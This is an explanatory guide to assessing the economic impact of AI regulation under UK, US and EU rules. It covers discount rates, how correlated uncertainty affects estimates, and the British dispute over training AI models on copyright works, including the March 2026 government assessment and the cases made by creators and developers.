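# How to Assess the Economic Impact of AI Rules When the Technology's Value Is Uncertain

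## What an impact assessment does and which rules govern it

An impact assessment is an official document that estimates the effects of a proposed rule and its alternatives before a government decides. Officials in the department or agency behind the rule usually write it, and ministers, legislators, judges and lobbyists then argue over it. Britain, the United States and the European Union each have a rulebook for these assessments. The rulebooks differ on points that can reverse an assessment's conclusion, but they share the same basic method, which is to estimate what would happen with and without the rule and compare the two.

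Governments developed impact assessment for policies such as road schemes, air pollution limits and workplace safety rules, where analysts have data from past experience. They now use it for AI rules, such as those on whether developers may copy books and music to train their models, whether an outsider must test a model before release, and when a company may let software decide who gets a job interview. The same steps work well enough for these rules, though analysts have much less data.

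### The steps of an assessment

A government might consider requiring every developer of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) to pay an outside laboratory to test each new model before release. The analyst first has to explain what problem the rule solves and why nobody will solve it otherwise. Here the argument might be that developers test too little because they pay for the testing while other people bear much of the harm from a bad release. Economists call this a market failure. Cordes (2026) notes in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that, under the American guidance, agencies should discuss the market failure that justifies their rule.

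Analysts next list the government's options, which could include requiring outside tests, letting developers test their own models and publish the results, making developers report incidents, or changing nothing. *The Green Book* (2026), HM Treasury's British manual for this work, has analysts narrow a long list of options to a short one that always includes "business as usual".

Analysts measure every effect of a rule against the counterfactual, which is what would happen without the rule. In Britain this is called "business as usual", though it is not the same as the situation today. Frontier developers already test their models and would probably continue without a rule. If the rule requires ten tests a year and developers would have run eight anyway, the analyst may count only the costs and benefits of the two extra tests.

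The analyst then lists the costs and benefits of each option and puts a monetary value on as many as possible. Costs might include laboratory fees, staff time and weeks of delay, while benefits might include smaller losses from fraud or hacked systems. The analyst describes the rest in words or counts. HM Treasury also asks for an explicit correction for optimism bias, the tendency of official appraisals to understate costs and overstate benefits.

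All these figures are guesses to some degree, so the analyst varies them to see how the conclusion changes. This can reveal the switching value, the level an assumption would have to reach to overturn the conclusion. If the tests cost £50 million a year and a serious incident does £200 million of damage, the rule breaks even by preventing one incident every four years. A reader who doesn't know how many incidents the tests would prevent can still judge whether one every four years is plausible.

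The analyst also sets out who gains and who pays. A flat testing fee might be trivial for a company with billions in revenue but ruinous for a start-up.

An impact assessment ends with a recommendation, which need not be the option with the highest ratio of benefits to costs. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2026), a progress report on its reforms, explains that a proposal with a ratio below one may still be worth doing if it has large benefits that nobody can price. Officials also should not use the ratios to rank proposals with different objectives. Considering unpriced benefits is sensible, but it could be misused in the case of AI, where almost anyone can assert an enormous unpriced benefit or harm. For roughly this reason, HM Treasury wants rigorous scrutiny of proposals with low ratios.

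### What goes into the sum

Cost-benefit analysis adds up a policy's gains and losses to a defined group of people, in money where possible, and compares the totals. HM Treasury counts residents of the United Kingdom. The American guidance, Cordes explains, centres on citizens and residents of the United States, and agencies report effects abroad separately. If a British rule made a model safer for its users in Brazil, the main total would therefore exclude that benefit.

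The gains and losses are mostly changes in surplus, which is what buyers would have paid above the price plus what sellers receive above their costs. Someone who would pay £30 a month for an AI assistant and pays £20 has a surplus of £10. If serving that customer costs the company £15, the company has a surplus of £5. Together they are £15 a month better off because the service exists. A rule that kept the service off the market for a year would therefore cost society £180 for that customer, not the £240 in lost subscriptions.

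A transfer is money that moves from one group to another without changing the total. If an AI developer has to pay a novelist £1,000 for a book it has already copied, the developer loses £1,000 and the novelist gains it. The payment may also lead the novelist to write more and the developer to train fewer models, and those changes count in an assessment. Some critics think impact assessments are a poor fit for rules that mainly move money. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026) excerpts an article by Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center, who want such rules exempted from the American assessment requirement.

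Robinson (2025), in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, points out that net benefits are the same whether an analyst counts a side effect as a cost or as a negative benefit, provided the sign is right. The ratio of benefits to costs, however, depends on that choice. If a testing rule prevents harm worth 50, costs 20 to comply with, and delays useful products at a loss of 10, the net benefit is 20 either way. Counting the delay as a cost gives a ratio of 50 to 30, or about 1.7, while subtracting it from the benefits gives 40 to 20, or 2. Anyone comparing two assessments of AI rules by their ratios should first check how each one counted side effects.

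### Discounting

Costs and benefits arrive in different years, so analysts convert them to present value, which is what a future amount is worth today. After removing inflation, they divide the amount by (1 + r) once for every year of waiting, where r is the discount rate:

present value = amount in year t ÷ (1 + r)^t

The choice of r does a great deal of work. Here is what 100, arriving in 30 years, is worth today at the rates that appear in the British and American rulebooks:

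| Discount rate | Value today of 100 in 30 years | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 64 | UK rate for health effects, February 2026 |
| 2% | 55 | US guidance of 2023, since withdrawn |
| 3% | 41 | UK headline rate since autumn 2026; lower US rate |
| 3.5% | 36 | UK headline rate until autumn 2026 |
| 7% | 13 | Higher US rate |

A rule that costs 40 today and brings a single benefit of 100 in 30 years fails a cost-benefit test at a discount rate of 3.5% but passes at 3%. Britain's half-point cut in 2026 would change the result.

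According to HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the old British discount rate of 3.5% was the sum of three parts. The first was 0.5% for impatience, and the second was 1% for risks that appraisals normally leave out, such as natural disasters. The third was a 2% wealth effect, included because the Treasury expected people to become richer, and an extra pound means less to richer people. The Treasury calculated this effect by multiplying the expected growth in consumption per person, 2% a year, by 1, a figure for how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer.

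The Treasury asked two economists, Mark Freeman and Ben Groom, to review this rate, and they thought the growth figure was too high. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), they put growth at 1.5%, raised the multiplier to 1.25, and subtracted 0.5 percentage points because the chance of a rare economic disaster makes saving for the future more valuable. These changes give a rate of 1.875%. After comparing it with government bond yields, a survey and foreign practice, they settled on 2%. They then added 1 percentage point because most public projects pay off best when the economy is already doing well, which brought the rate to 3%.

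The growth term makes the discount rate depend on how much AI raises growth. If AI lifted growth in consumption to 4% a year, the same formula would give 5% instead of 1.875%, and 100 in 30 years would be worth 23 today instead of 57. So the more an analyst expects from AI, the less each pound of its distant benefits is worth today, and the same goes for distant harms priced in money. An assessment that assumes an AI boom in its benefits but ordinary growth in its discount rate contradicts itself. Freeman and Groom, who use "project" to cover regulations as well as spending, write that transformational projects "may even affect the growth rate of the economy itself". For these they recommend explicit welfare analysis, which means modelling people's wellbeing directly under each outcome.

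### The rulebooks in late 2026

The current Green Book dates from February 2026. Departments must follow it for significant public spending and should use it for the impact assessments that accompany regulations. The Treasury announced a cut in the book's discount rate to 3% on 4 September, as Parashuraman reported for Reuters, and the Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed it in the Budget. The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, says ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. The Treasury published its formal response on 28 October, according to EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026), and updated its discounting guidance the same day, so British assessments that still rely on the February tables are out of date.

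In the review, Freeman and Groom recommended a discount rate of 1.5% for projects that act as insurance for society, whose benefits are largest when things go very badly, such as pandemic preparedness and defences against the largest terrorist attacks. This could matter a good deal for AI, because a rule meant to prevent an AI catastrophe looks like a candidate. At 1.5%, preventing a loss of 100 in 30 years is worth 64 today, compared with 41 at 3%. But under their proposal, a department could use the lower rate only if it persuaded the Treasury that the project was this kind of insurance, and an AI rule whose main effect is to reduce everyday fraud probably would not qualify.

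Since 1993, Executive Order 12866 has required US federal agencies to assess their major rules, with a full analysis for rules that have an effect of $100 million or more a year. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, explains how to do this work in Circular A-4. OMB issued the circular in 2003 and revised it in November 2023. The Trump administration rescinded the revision in January 2025, and Cordes confirmed in February 2026 that the 2003 text was in force again.

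The reversal changed more than the wording. The revision had replaced the two older discount rates, 3% and 7%, with a single rate of 2%, which the White House's *Valuing the Future* (2024) defended as closer to what government bonds then paid. It also recommended weighting gains and losses by who receives them and counting effects worldwide, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. With the old text back, an agency reports its results at both 3% and 7%. The rule that costs 40 now and returns 100 in 30 years passes at one rate and fails at the other, inside the same document. (OMB also publishes discount rates every year under a different circular, A-94. OMB (2026) warned that the latest set does not apply to regulatory analysis, so an analyst should not borrow from it.)

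Agencies' analyses fall well short of the guidance. Robinson notes that the analyses of many major American rules lack reasonably complete estimates of benefits and costs, and that some don't quantify the benefits at all. Farber (2026) argues in *Regulatory Blind Spots* that agencies now rolling back rules seem to overlook key benefits of those rules. The administration's "one-in, ten-out" policy also requires agencies to offset the cost of a new rule by removing old ones, however large the new rule's benefits. A federal AI rule could therefore pass its cost-benefit test easily and still stall because the agency lacks offsets. CEI's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026), from a think tank that favours deregulation, cites a count of 59 significant deregulatory actions against 28 regulatory ones.

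The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, follows its own Better Regulation guidelines, last fully reissued in 2021. They call for an impact assessment when a Commission initiative is likely to have significant economic, social or environmental effects and the Commission has a real choice between options. The steps are similar to the British ones: defining the problem, setting out the options and comparing their effects.

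### Which AI rules need an assessment

Whether an AI rule gets an assessment depends more on who makes it than on how much it matters. The American order applies to federal agencies but not to Congress. An agency that required outside tests of frontier models would have to estimate the costs and benefits, but Congress could put the same requirement in a statute without anyone having to do so. The Congressional Budget Office would estimate the statute's effect on the federal budget and the cost of any mandates on companies, but not the value of the harm prevented. Independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive uses of AI, were exempt from the order for decades until President Trump brought them under it in February 2025.

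States, where much American AI law now originates, also treat legislation and agency rules differently. California's legislature passed SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency for frontier developers, without a full cost-benefit analysis. But the California Privacy Protection Agency had to produce an economic assessment for its regulations on automated decisions, because state law requires one for agency rules above a certain cost.

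In the EU, rules can escape assessment later in the process, when legislators amend a proposal. The Commission published an impact assessment with its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021, comparing options that ranged from a voluntary label to binding requirements for every AI system. The proposal contained no dedicated regime for general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added those duties during negotiations, so the 2021 assessment did not cover them. Both institutions have agreed to assess their own substantial amendments only when they think it appropriate. British departments normally publish assessments for government bills as well as regulations, so statutes are less likely to escape assessment there, though late amendments still can. Voluntary codes and commitments by AI companies usually go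 unassessed everywhere, even when companies feel they have little choice about signing.

### Why AI rules are hard to assess

An analyst assessing a speed limit knows roughly what driving is worth, how many people die in crashes and how drivers respond to limits. For a frontier AI rule, the technology's benefits, its possible harms and the rule's effect on either are all uncertain. A testing requirement might catch dangerous models, or developers might learn to pass the tests without making their models safer. The requirement might slow adoption, or speed it up by reassuring customers.

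These uncertainties are also linked, so estimating each one separately and multiplying the averages can give a badly wrong answer. In an invented example, two futures are equally likely. In the first, AI is a modest technology with benefits of 10 a year and harms of 1. In the second, it is enormously powerful, with benefits of 1,000 and harms of 500. A testing rule reduces the benefits by 2% in either future. It prevents 40% of the harm from modest AI but only 4% of the harm from powerful AI, because more capable systems are harder to test.

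An analyst has to describe each possible future separately, with its own benefits, harms and response to the rule, before averaging. Here, the rule prevents harm of 0.4 a year in the modest future and 20 in the powerful one. The average is 10.2, against an average cost of 10.1, so the rule barely breaks even. Averaging each quantity separately makes the rule look much better, because it then seems to prevent 22% of an average harm of about 250, a gain of 55 a year, for a cost of about 10. This overstates the gain by applying the tests' success in the modest future to the harms of the powerful one.

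## The British case: creative industries against AI developers

Britain's argument over training AI on copyright works involves all of these difficulties. The creative industries have decades of sales and employment figures. The AI industry is much smaller, and nobody knows whether it will stay that way or change the whole economy. Parliament ordered ministers to publish an economic assessment of the options, but the one they published in March 2026 did not estimate the costs or benefits of any option in money.

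### How the dispute arose

To train a model, a developer collects an enormous quantity of text, images or music, copies it into a form a computer can process, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until they capture patterns in the material. Much of this material is under copyright, which in Britain gives owners control over copying. A text and data mining exception lets people copy works for computer analysis without permission, but Britain's covers only non-commercial research. Japan and Singapore allow commercial mining too. American developers rely on "fair use", a doctrine that courts apply case by case. Most frontier training happens in places like the United States, and the UK government's March assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports no known frontier training in British data centres.

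The courts have not settled much. The picture library Getty Images sued Stability AI, an image-generation company, but dropped its main claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The High Court ruled in November 2025 that the finished model was not an "infringing copy", and Getty obtained permission to appeal. Unless the appeal succeeds, a developer can apparently train a model abroad on British photographs and offer it to British customers without infringing British copyright.

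Governments have been trying to resolve the matter since 2021, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026). One proposed an exception for mining of any kind in 2022, abandoned it, and then failed to broker a voluntary code. In December 2024 the current government consulted on four options:

- **Option 0:** leave the law alone.
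- **Option 1:** require a licence in every case, make developers disclose their training data, and apply British copyright rules to any model offered in Britain, wherever the developer trained it.
- **Option 2:** let developers copy any work they can lawfully access, for any purpose, with no right for owners to refuse.
- **Option 3:** create the same exception but let owners opt out, and require developers to disclose what they use. The European Union has a similar system.

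Ministers said they preferred option 3. The public did not. Of roughly 10,000 people and organisations who answered the online survey, 88% wanted option 1, 3% wanted option 3 and 0.5% wanted option 2. (Respondents to a consultation choose themselves, so these figures measure how well each side mobilised as much as what the country thinks.)

Meanwhile Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, was trying to amend a data bill to make developers reveal which works they had used. The amendments failed, but the government made concessions. Section 135 of the resulting Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required ministers to assess the economic impact of all four options on copyright owners, AI developers and AI users, including individuals and small firms. They published the assessment on 18 March 2026, one day before the deadline.

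### What the assessment found

Officials first measured the size of each sector by gross value added (GVA), the value of a sector's output minus the goods and services it buys in. The creative industries produced £146 billion of GVA in 2024, nearly 6% of the economy. The AI sector produced about £12 billion and might reach £20–90 billion in 2030. The two sectors overlap, because £62 billion of the creative total comes from software and computer services, a category that includes many AI firms.

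The largest figure is for AI adoption by businesses across the economy, rather than for either sector alone. Officials estimate that this adoption could add £55–140 billion of GVA in 2030. They based the estimate on OECD work and called it highly uncertain.

They then chose two counterfactuals for what would happen if the government did nothing. In the first, the licensing market stays limited. Developers keep training in permissive countries and pay for little of what they can find openly online. In the second, the market expands without British intervention, because foreign courts or legislators restrict unlicensed training, or because website owners get better at blocking the programs that collect data.

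There is some evidence for each future. Officials counted about 14 major licensing deals in 2024 in which four American AI firms licensed material from content companies with a British parent. Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, has begun blocking AI data collectors by default unless they pay. But most deals so far seem to cover archives and other restricted material. Blocking tools fully protect only a minority of sites, and AI is getting better at evading them.

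The effects of the three reforms depend heavily on which future arrives:

| Option | If licensing stays limited | If licensing expands anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1: licences in every case | Creators could gain a lot of new income, unless developers withdraw their models from Britain | Creators gain less and developers face less extra cost, since they already buy more licences |
| 2: broad exception | Little changes for foreign developers, who train elsewhere; some British developers gain | Creators lose more income, and Britain attracts more developers because it is unusually permissive |
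| 3: exception with opt-out | Little changes, because developers can still use the works abroad | Creators may lose some licensing income, and AI growth may be stronger |

Each reform tends to help and hurt the same people whether or not licensing takes off elsewhere, but the amounts differ. A broad exception matters most if licensing does take off, and compulsory licensing matters most if it doesn't. An analyst who could forecast the American court cases would therefore know much more about the size of the gains and losses in Britain, but still wouldn't know which option was best.

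Officials' main worry about option 1 was that developers would delay releasing their models in Britain or withdraw them. They noted that Meta cancelled the European release of one of its Llama models in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation, but also that developers had not pulled out of the EU over its transparency rules. Neither example involved anything close to a requirement to license everything in a model's training data, and officials found little evidence on how the cost of licensing would compare with developers' British revenue.

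Option 2 would help AI developers the most and would probably reduce creators' licensing income the most. Officials expected most of the savings to go to foreign developers. Those savings would be a loss to Britain, whereas a fee that a British developer stops paying a British publisher is only a transfer within the country.

Option 3 would resemble option 2 if few owners opt out, and the present law if most do. It would also give owners new work, such as tagging their files and checking whether developers respected the tags. This work would be hardest for small businesses, and 93% of creative firms have fewer than ten employees.

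If a copyright rule reduced the gains from AI adoption by 1%, Britain would lose between £550 million and £1.4 billion of GVA in 2030. Officials estimate the world market for AI training data at £2.2 billion, though it would presumably be larger if developers paid for everything they used. A small effect on adoption could therefore outweigh any plausible change in licensing income.

But the evidence for such an effect is weak. In an Office for National Statistics survey, only about 1% of businesses said copyright risk was preventing or delaying their use of AI. Many firms buy finished products built on foreign models, which would remain available under options 0, 2 and 3. Option 1 could seriously damage adoption, but mainly if important developers left.

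After setting all this out, officials declined to put a monetary value on any cost or benefit or to name a preferred option. They said this was proportionate while the evidence was changing so fast, and that any legislation would come with a full assessment. Their caution was reasonable, but they could have tested a range of assumptions, or worked out how many models would have to be withdrawn to cancel out the gains from option 1. Publishing sector totals without estimates for the options made it easy for readers to compare the totals instead, though these measure the size of each sector and not how much a rule would change it.

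### The creators' case

The House of Lords committee reported 12 days before the assessment appeared and concluded that it would be "a poor bet" to sacrifice Britain's creative capacity for "speculative AI gains". It argued that creative businesses already contribute a great deal, that an exception would predictably weaken developers' reasons to pay them, and that nobody has shown it would make the AI sector much larger. The committee therefore wanted the government to rule out option 3, require developers to disclose their training data, and help a licensing market grow.

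The creative industries had plenty of testimony about harm from AI. In one survey, more than 58% of photographers said they had lost work to generative AI, and in another, 86% of authors said AI had reduced their earnings. A study for CISAC, an international confederation of creators' societies, predicted that music and audiovisual creators worldwide would lose a total of €22 billion by 2028. Deezer, a French streaming service, reported in January 2026 that people were uploading 60,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 39% of all new uploads.

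The Deezer figure is the most solid of these because the company used its own detection tool instead of asking people, but it counts uploads rather than listens. The surveys come from organisations that represent creators, and members who have lost work have more reason to reply.

A bigger problem is that most of these losses come from AI products competing with human work, which British copyright law may do little to change. An illustrator who loses a commission to an image generator trained in California loses it under option 0, and probably under options 2 and 3 too. Even under option 1, a developer could buy licences and keep competing. The UK government describes the effect of British copyright changes on AI's ability to replace human labour as highly uncertain. To assess a copyright exception, an analyst would also need to know how much licensing income it would eliminate, but developers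 and publishers keep most of their terms private. One deal whose terms were reported, between HarperCollins and Microsoft, paid authors $2,500 a book.

The word "bet" is also a little misleading, because no option stakes the whole of either sector. The committee compared £124 billion of creative output in 2023 with about £12 billion from AI in 2024. This leaves out AI adoption, where, as the committee itself had reported, the government expected the largest gains. The distinction between solid creative figures and speculative AI ones is also less clear than it looks. The committee repeated a forecast that creative GVA would reach £141 billion in 2030, but the government's figure for 2024 was already higher, perhaps because of revised data or a different price basis.

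The committee is on firmer ground when it asks those who want a new exception to show that it would work.

### The developers' case

Developers argue that current law keeps them from training models in Britain, and that other pro-AI policies can't make up for this. Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition, a lobby group, told the committee that copyright was a "ceiling to our ambition". Large companies can train abroad, but a small British firm that wants to adapt a model to a specialised task may not be able to. Polling by Public First for Microsoft found that 19% of British firms already did some text and data mining, and that 74% of those firms considered outside data essential.

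Matthew Sinclair of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members mostly favour an exception, said that any one work contributes "in effect, zero" to a large model. That may well be true, but developers have also said that they could not train leading models without copyright works. Both statements can hold, because a collection can be indispensable even if no single work in it is. A single author would still find it hard to bargain for much, which is a reason to consider collective licensing, where one body negotiates for many owners.

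Economists have a more general reason to favour copyright exceptions. A computer can analyse an existing work without using it up, so charging for access can block valuable uses. But creators who earn less may produce less. In a theoretical model by Yang and Zhang, which the government cites, lenient copyright can improve AI without discouraging creators when existing data is plentiful, but when data is scarce it holds back later AI development because people stop making the new material that models need. It is unclear which case will describe the next ten years, particularly as developers use more artificial data.

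Meta pointed the committee to a study by Europe Economics and the CCIA, which estimated that Britain would attract $6.4 billion of AI investment in 2025 with a commercial exception and between $1.9 billion and $3.2 billion without one. This is the strongest quantitative claim on the developers' side, but it has three weaknesses. The analysis drew on a survey of developers and investors, who stand to gain from the exception. It did not count any loss to creative businesses. It also estimated only investment, which is money spent, so an analyst would still have to estimate what Britain got in return and how the money would otherwise have been used.

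The UK government also cites research finding that technology and hardware firms spend 5.25% more on research and development in countries with fair use, but such countries differ in many other ways. Britain's share of the world's notable AI models fell from about 11% in 2010–14 to 3% in 2020–24 and to zero in 2025. Copyright law is not an obvious cause of this decline, because Parliament loosened it in 2014 by introducing the research exception. The remaining restrictions may have mattered more as models needed more data, but so did computing and energy costs.

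Other evidence suggests that copyright is not the main obstacle. Britain's AI sector more than doubled its output in 2024 under existing copyright law. Around a third of British AI start-ups told Tech Nation, an industry network, that they were considering moving abroad, citing funding and access to larger markets more often than regulation. This suggests that copyright matters a lot for training large general-purpose models in Britain, but much less for the sector as a whole. Frontier development, the part of the sector that a copyright exception could affect most directly, contributed about £2 billion in 2024.

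### The study the government did not publish

*Cost Benefit Analysis, copyright law and AI* (2026), by Ruth Towse, an economist formerly at Bournemouth University, describes a cost-benefit analysis that the government's culture department commissioned from a consultancy in 2025. The analysis compares the same four options up to 2035. Towse had a minor role in the study. The department considers it "sensitive" and asked her not to reveal its conclusions, so she gives only the broad result, which she calls fairly obvious. Stronger legal protection for the creative industries means slower economic growth, because AI is projected to grow faster than they are.

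Any study that projects rapid AI growth and assumes copyright holds some of it back will reach this result. The important question is how much growth copyright holds back, and the published evidence on that is limited.

Towse doubts the data. Statisticians have followed the creative industries for more than 20 years and the AI sector for only a few, so the study compares optimistic AI projections with actual creative growth. She objects in particular to the £20–90 billion range for 2030, which she says rests on two years of figures. That is not quite right, since officials took only the starting point from recent data and the growth rates from earlier technologies such as railways and mobile phones. It is unclear whether this makes the range more reliable.

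Towse also thinks the creative industries are too varied to treat as one sector. She reproduces a government estimate that AI could affect £34 billion of creative GVA by 2030, about 22% of the total. The share is 65% in publishing but only 9% in music and the performing arts. Consumer preferences are another gap in the analysis. A survey for the study found that people preferred human work to AI work. If they will also pay less for AI work, forecasts of cheap and abundant AI content overstate its value. But Towse admits that these attitudes may change as people get used to AI work.

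The assessment also needs an end date. Ten years seems reasonable for such an unpredictable technology, though Towse points out that this period might include a bubble. A ten-year assessment would also miss much of the slower damage that creators fear, such as talented people deciding over a generation that writing no longer pays.

More fundamentally, she argues that cost-benefit analysis suits copyright badly. It measures "how much" and neglects "how", so details such as whether owners must opt in or opt out tend to disappear. Creators' rights count only if losing them reduces somebody's income and consumption. Analysts often do work this way, but the method can address some of her concerns. Opting in and opting out impose different costs on different people, and an analyst can estimate them. Consent is harder to value in money, and the analysis cannot settle what the rules should be for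 a minister who thinks authors should control their work regardless of the economic effect.

Towse still thinks the exercise is worth doing because it exposes the assumptions behind a policy, any one of which could invalidate the result if it proved wrong. That benefit depends on other people being able to see those assumptions, which is a good argument for publishing the study.

### What the government did next

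On 18 March, the day the assessment came out, ministers said the opt-out exception was no longer their preferred option. They did not choose another, but planned a consultation on digital replicas (AI copies of a person's face or voice), a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content, and a review of the tools that creators can use to control their work online.

Responsibility for AI then moved in July, when the government launched an AI Taskforce under Kanishka Narayan, the first AI minister to sit in the Cabinet. World IP Review's headline, *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK's first Cabinet-level AI Minister*, reflected one industry's reaction. In August Baroness Keeley, who chairs the Lords committee, pressed the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI* (Keeley, 2026). More than 10,000 people signed Edward Phelan's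 petition, *Protect creators' rights*, which asked for a legal duty on developers to disclose the works they train on. The government replied that it would look at best practice on disclosure as part of its review.

In October, Caroline Dinenage, chair of the relevant House of Commons committee, asked in the letter *AI and copyright* (2026) which minister and department now led on the subject. She also asked when the replicas consultation, due that summer, would begin, and noted that the government had not yet said what regulatory action it intended to take.

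The Budget gave another £23 million to the AI Economics Institute, a government-backed research body, according to a minister's parliamentary answer, *Labour Market* (Fookes and Western, 2026). The institute's remit covers productivity and jobs, so its research could improve the adoption estimates, though not necessarily the evidence on copyright. Performers were still waiting for protection at the end of November, when Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and others signed an open letter asking for a right to object to unauthorised AI replicas (Inquisitr, *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights*, 2026).

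The Lords committee asked ministers for a final decision within 12 months, by March 2027. If they decide to change the law, they will have to produce the full assessment they put off in 2026.

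## Measuring what a rule changes, not how big a sector is

Both sides of the British dispute quote totals. Setting the creative industries' £146 billion of GVA against the AI sector's £12 billion sounds like a case for protecting creators, while the £55–140 billion that AI adoption might add in 2030 sounds like a case for helping developers. None of these figures helps much in choosing an option, because no option would abolish publishing or switch off AI. Each would leave a sector somewhat larger or smaller than it would otherwise have been, and only those changes belong in the assessment:

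net effect of a rule = surplus with the rule − surplus without it, added up over everyone who counts

Suppose a copyright exception shrank the creative industries by 0.1% and enlarged the AI sector by 5%. Creators would lose £146 million and AI firms would gain £600 million, even though the creative industries are 12 times larger. With the percentages swapped, creators would lose £7.3 billion and AI firms would gain £12 million. The size of each sector matters only as the base for these percentages, which are harder to estimate.

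The News Media Association's *Big Tech ‘Fantasy Economics’ Fails To Demonstrate Weakening UK Copyright Law Will* (2026) shows how easily a sector's size gets confused with a rule's effect. The association represents British news publishers, and with two other publishers' bodies it paid the consultancy Oliver & Ohlbaum to review three studies that favour a copyright exception. It complains that none of the studies estimates the effect on creative businesses, and then cites the £146 billion. The complaint is fair, but the missing number is the loss an exception would cause, which could be a tiny fraction of £146 billion. In CCIA's *Oliver & Ohlbaum’s attack on UK AI sector research* (2026), Matthew Sinclair replies that the studies were never meant as complete assessments and that the government should combine them with other evidence. That is reasonable, as long as nobody presents a one-sided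 estimate as a net gain for the country.

HM Treasury tells officials not to compare options by their effect on GDP or GVA, although growth can still be a reason for the policy. Most proposals are too small to change national output noticeably, and analysts can rarely estimate a credible difference in output between options.

### Output is not welfare

GVA is roughly wages plus profits, so it leaves out whatever users would have paid above the price. For AI, this could be most of the benefit, since many people use free versions.

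The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* tries to measure the missing part. It estimates American consumers' surplus from tools such as ChatGPT and Claude at $116 billion a year in July 2025 and $183 billion in July 2026. The team asked samples of adults whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for various sums, then multiplied the average value by the number of users. A small group of users accounts for much of the total. In the March 2026 survey, users wanted an average of $124.50 to go without the tools for a month, but the median was only $11.40. British officials would also have to treat these values with some caution, because HM Treasury prefers evidence from what people do over what they say in surveys.

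A more important limitation for assessing a rule is that respondents put a price on losing every AI tool at once. If a copyright rule kept one model out of Britain, its users would lose only the difference in value between that model and the next best one. The $183 billion is therefore still a total for the whole sector, though a better measure than GVA.

An analyst who counts surplus for AI also has to count it for books, films and music, since many readers would pay well over the cover price for a favourite novel. Comparing AI's surplus with publishing's GVA would favour AI simply because the two measures include different things.

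GVA and welfare can move in opposite directions. If a free AI tool replaces £100 million of paid translation, GVA may fall until the translators find other work. Meanwhile, their former customers still get the translations and have an extra £100 million to spend.

### Workers and capital have other uses

Lobbyists often present jobs and investment as benefits in themselves. HM Treasury normally has analysts assume full displacement, meaning that everyone who takes a job created by a policy leaves another job elsewhere in the economy. If an exception led AI companies to hire 1,000 people who each produce £60,000 a year, and those people previously produced £50,000 each, the gain would be £10 million a year, not £60 million.

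The same reasoning lowers the estimate of losses. An illustrator who earned £30,000 and moves to a job paying £24,000 has lost £6,000 a year, plus the cost of searching and retraining. This probably understates the harm, because many people accept low pay in order to do creative work and would not consider an office job at the same salary as good. Some won't find other work, and HM Treasury notes that unemployed people are less happy than their lost income alone would explain. Analysts may assume less than full displacement, but they need compelling evidence and the approval of their department's chief economist.

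Some of the AI investment that Europe Economics expects an exception to attract would otherwise have gone into other British businesses, and the engineers, land and electricity for a new data centre could have produced something else. The gain is only the extra value that this money and these resources produce when used for AI instead.

### When a licence fee changes the total

A licence fee for an existing work is primarily a transfer from developer to owner. HM Treasury allows analysts to leave transfers out or to enter them as both a cost and a benefit. Both methods give the same net benefit, but the second moves the benefit-cost ratio towards one. If real benefits are 30 and real costs are 10, the ratio is 3. Counting a fee of 100 as both a cost and a benefit lowers the ratio to 130/110, or about 1.2.

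But fees can also affect what people create next. Peukert (2025), in *The economics of copyright and AI*, a paper for the European Parliament, separates the stock of existing works from the flow of new ones. Paying for the stock cannot enlarge it. Paying for the flow might, and AI may need that flow because old data goes stale. In simplified form, his model is:

value of AI = value with fully fresh data × μ^m

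Here μ is the number of new works made each year divided by the number needed to replace those that go stale, with a maximum of 1, and m measures how much freshness matters. If developers can use 1,000 works and 5% go stale each year, creators must make 50 new ones a year to replace them. If they make only 40, μ is 0.8. With m at 0.5, AI then loses about 11% of its value.

A fee that brings back the missing ten works therefore raises the total. In this model, a higher fee adds nothing to the value of AI, but it moves more money to creators, raises prices for users and costs more to administer. In Peukert's illustrative simulation, a compulsory licence at a modest fee set by a regulator produces total welfare of $98.8 billion a year, compared with $79.8 billion under an exception without payment. Creators receive only about $2.2 billion of that $98.8 billion, and nearly all of it covers the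 cost of making the extra works. If developers and owners bargain over fees instead, creators are about $32 billion better off than under the compulsory licence, but total welfare is $14 billion lower.

Peukert warns that these numbers are not policy advice, and they depend heavily on m, which nobody has measured well. In one experiment with news recommendations, personal data lost its usefulness within a day and a half, though literature presumably stays useful for much longer.

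The evidence that creators cut back comes mainly from stock photography. Peukert and colleagues found that uploads to the photo site Unsplash fell by roughly 20% after it released images for commercial AI training, and another study found a 21% drop on a platform that used its contributors' material. A third found a similar drop in human-made images after a site began accepting AI-generated ones, but that drop probably reflects competition from AI, which a training fee would not remove. None of the studies establishes why people uploaded less, and stock photos are unusually easy for AI to replace, so the 20% figure is not a reliable guide to novels or films.

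The number of works a fee would bring back is also uncertain. Historical evidence suggests that new rights can encourage new work. Composers in the parts of Italy that received French copyright law under Napoleon wrote more and better operas. But longer copyright terms in Britain in 1814 and the United States in 1998 raised prices and produced little or no extra creation. An assessment that counts a licensing scheme's benefits should therefore show how much of the money would reach people who are still deciding what to make.

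### Counting each firm once

Software and IT, which include many AI firms, make up 42% of the creative industries' GVA. Comparing the creative industries' £146 billion with the AI sector's £12 billion therefore counts some companies on both sides. Without software and IT, the creative total is £84 billion.

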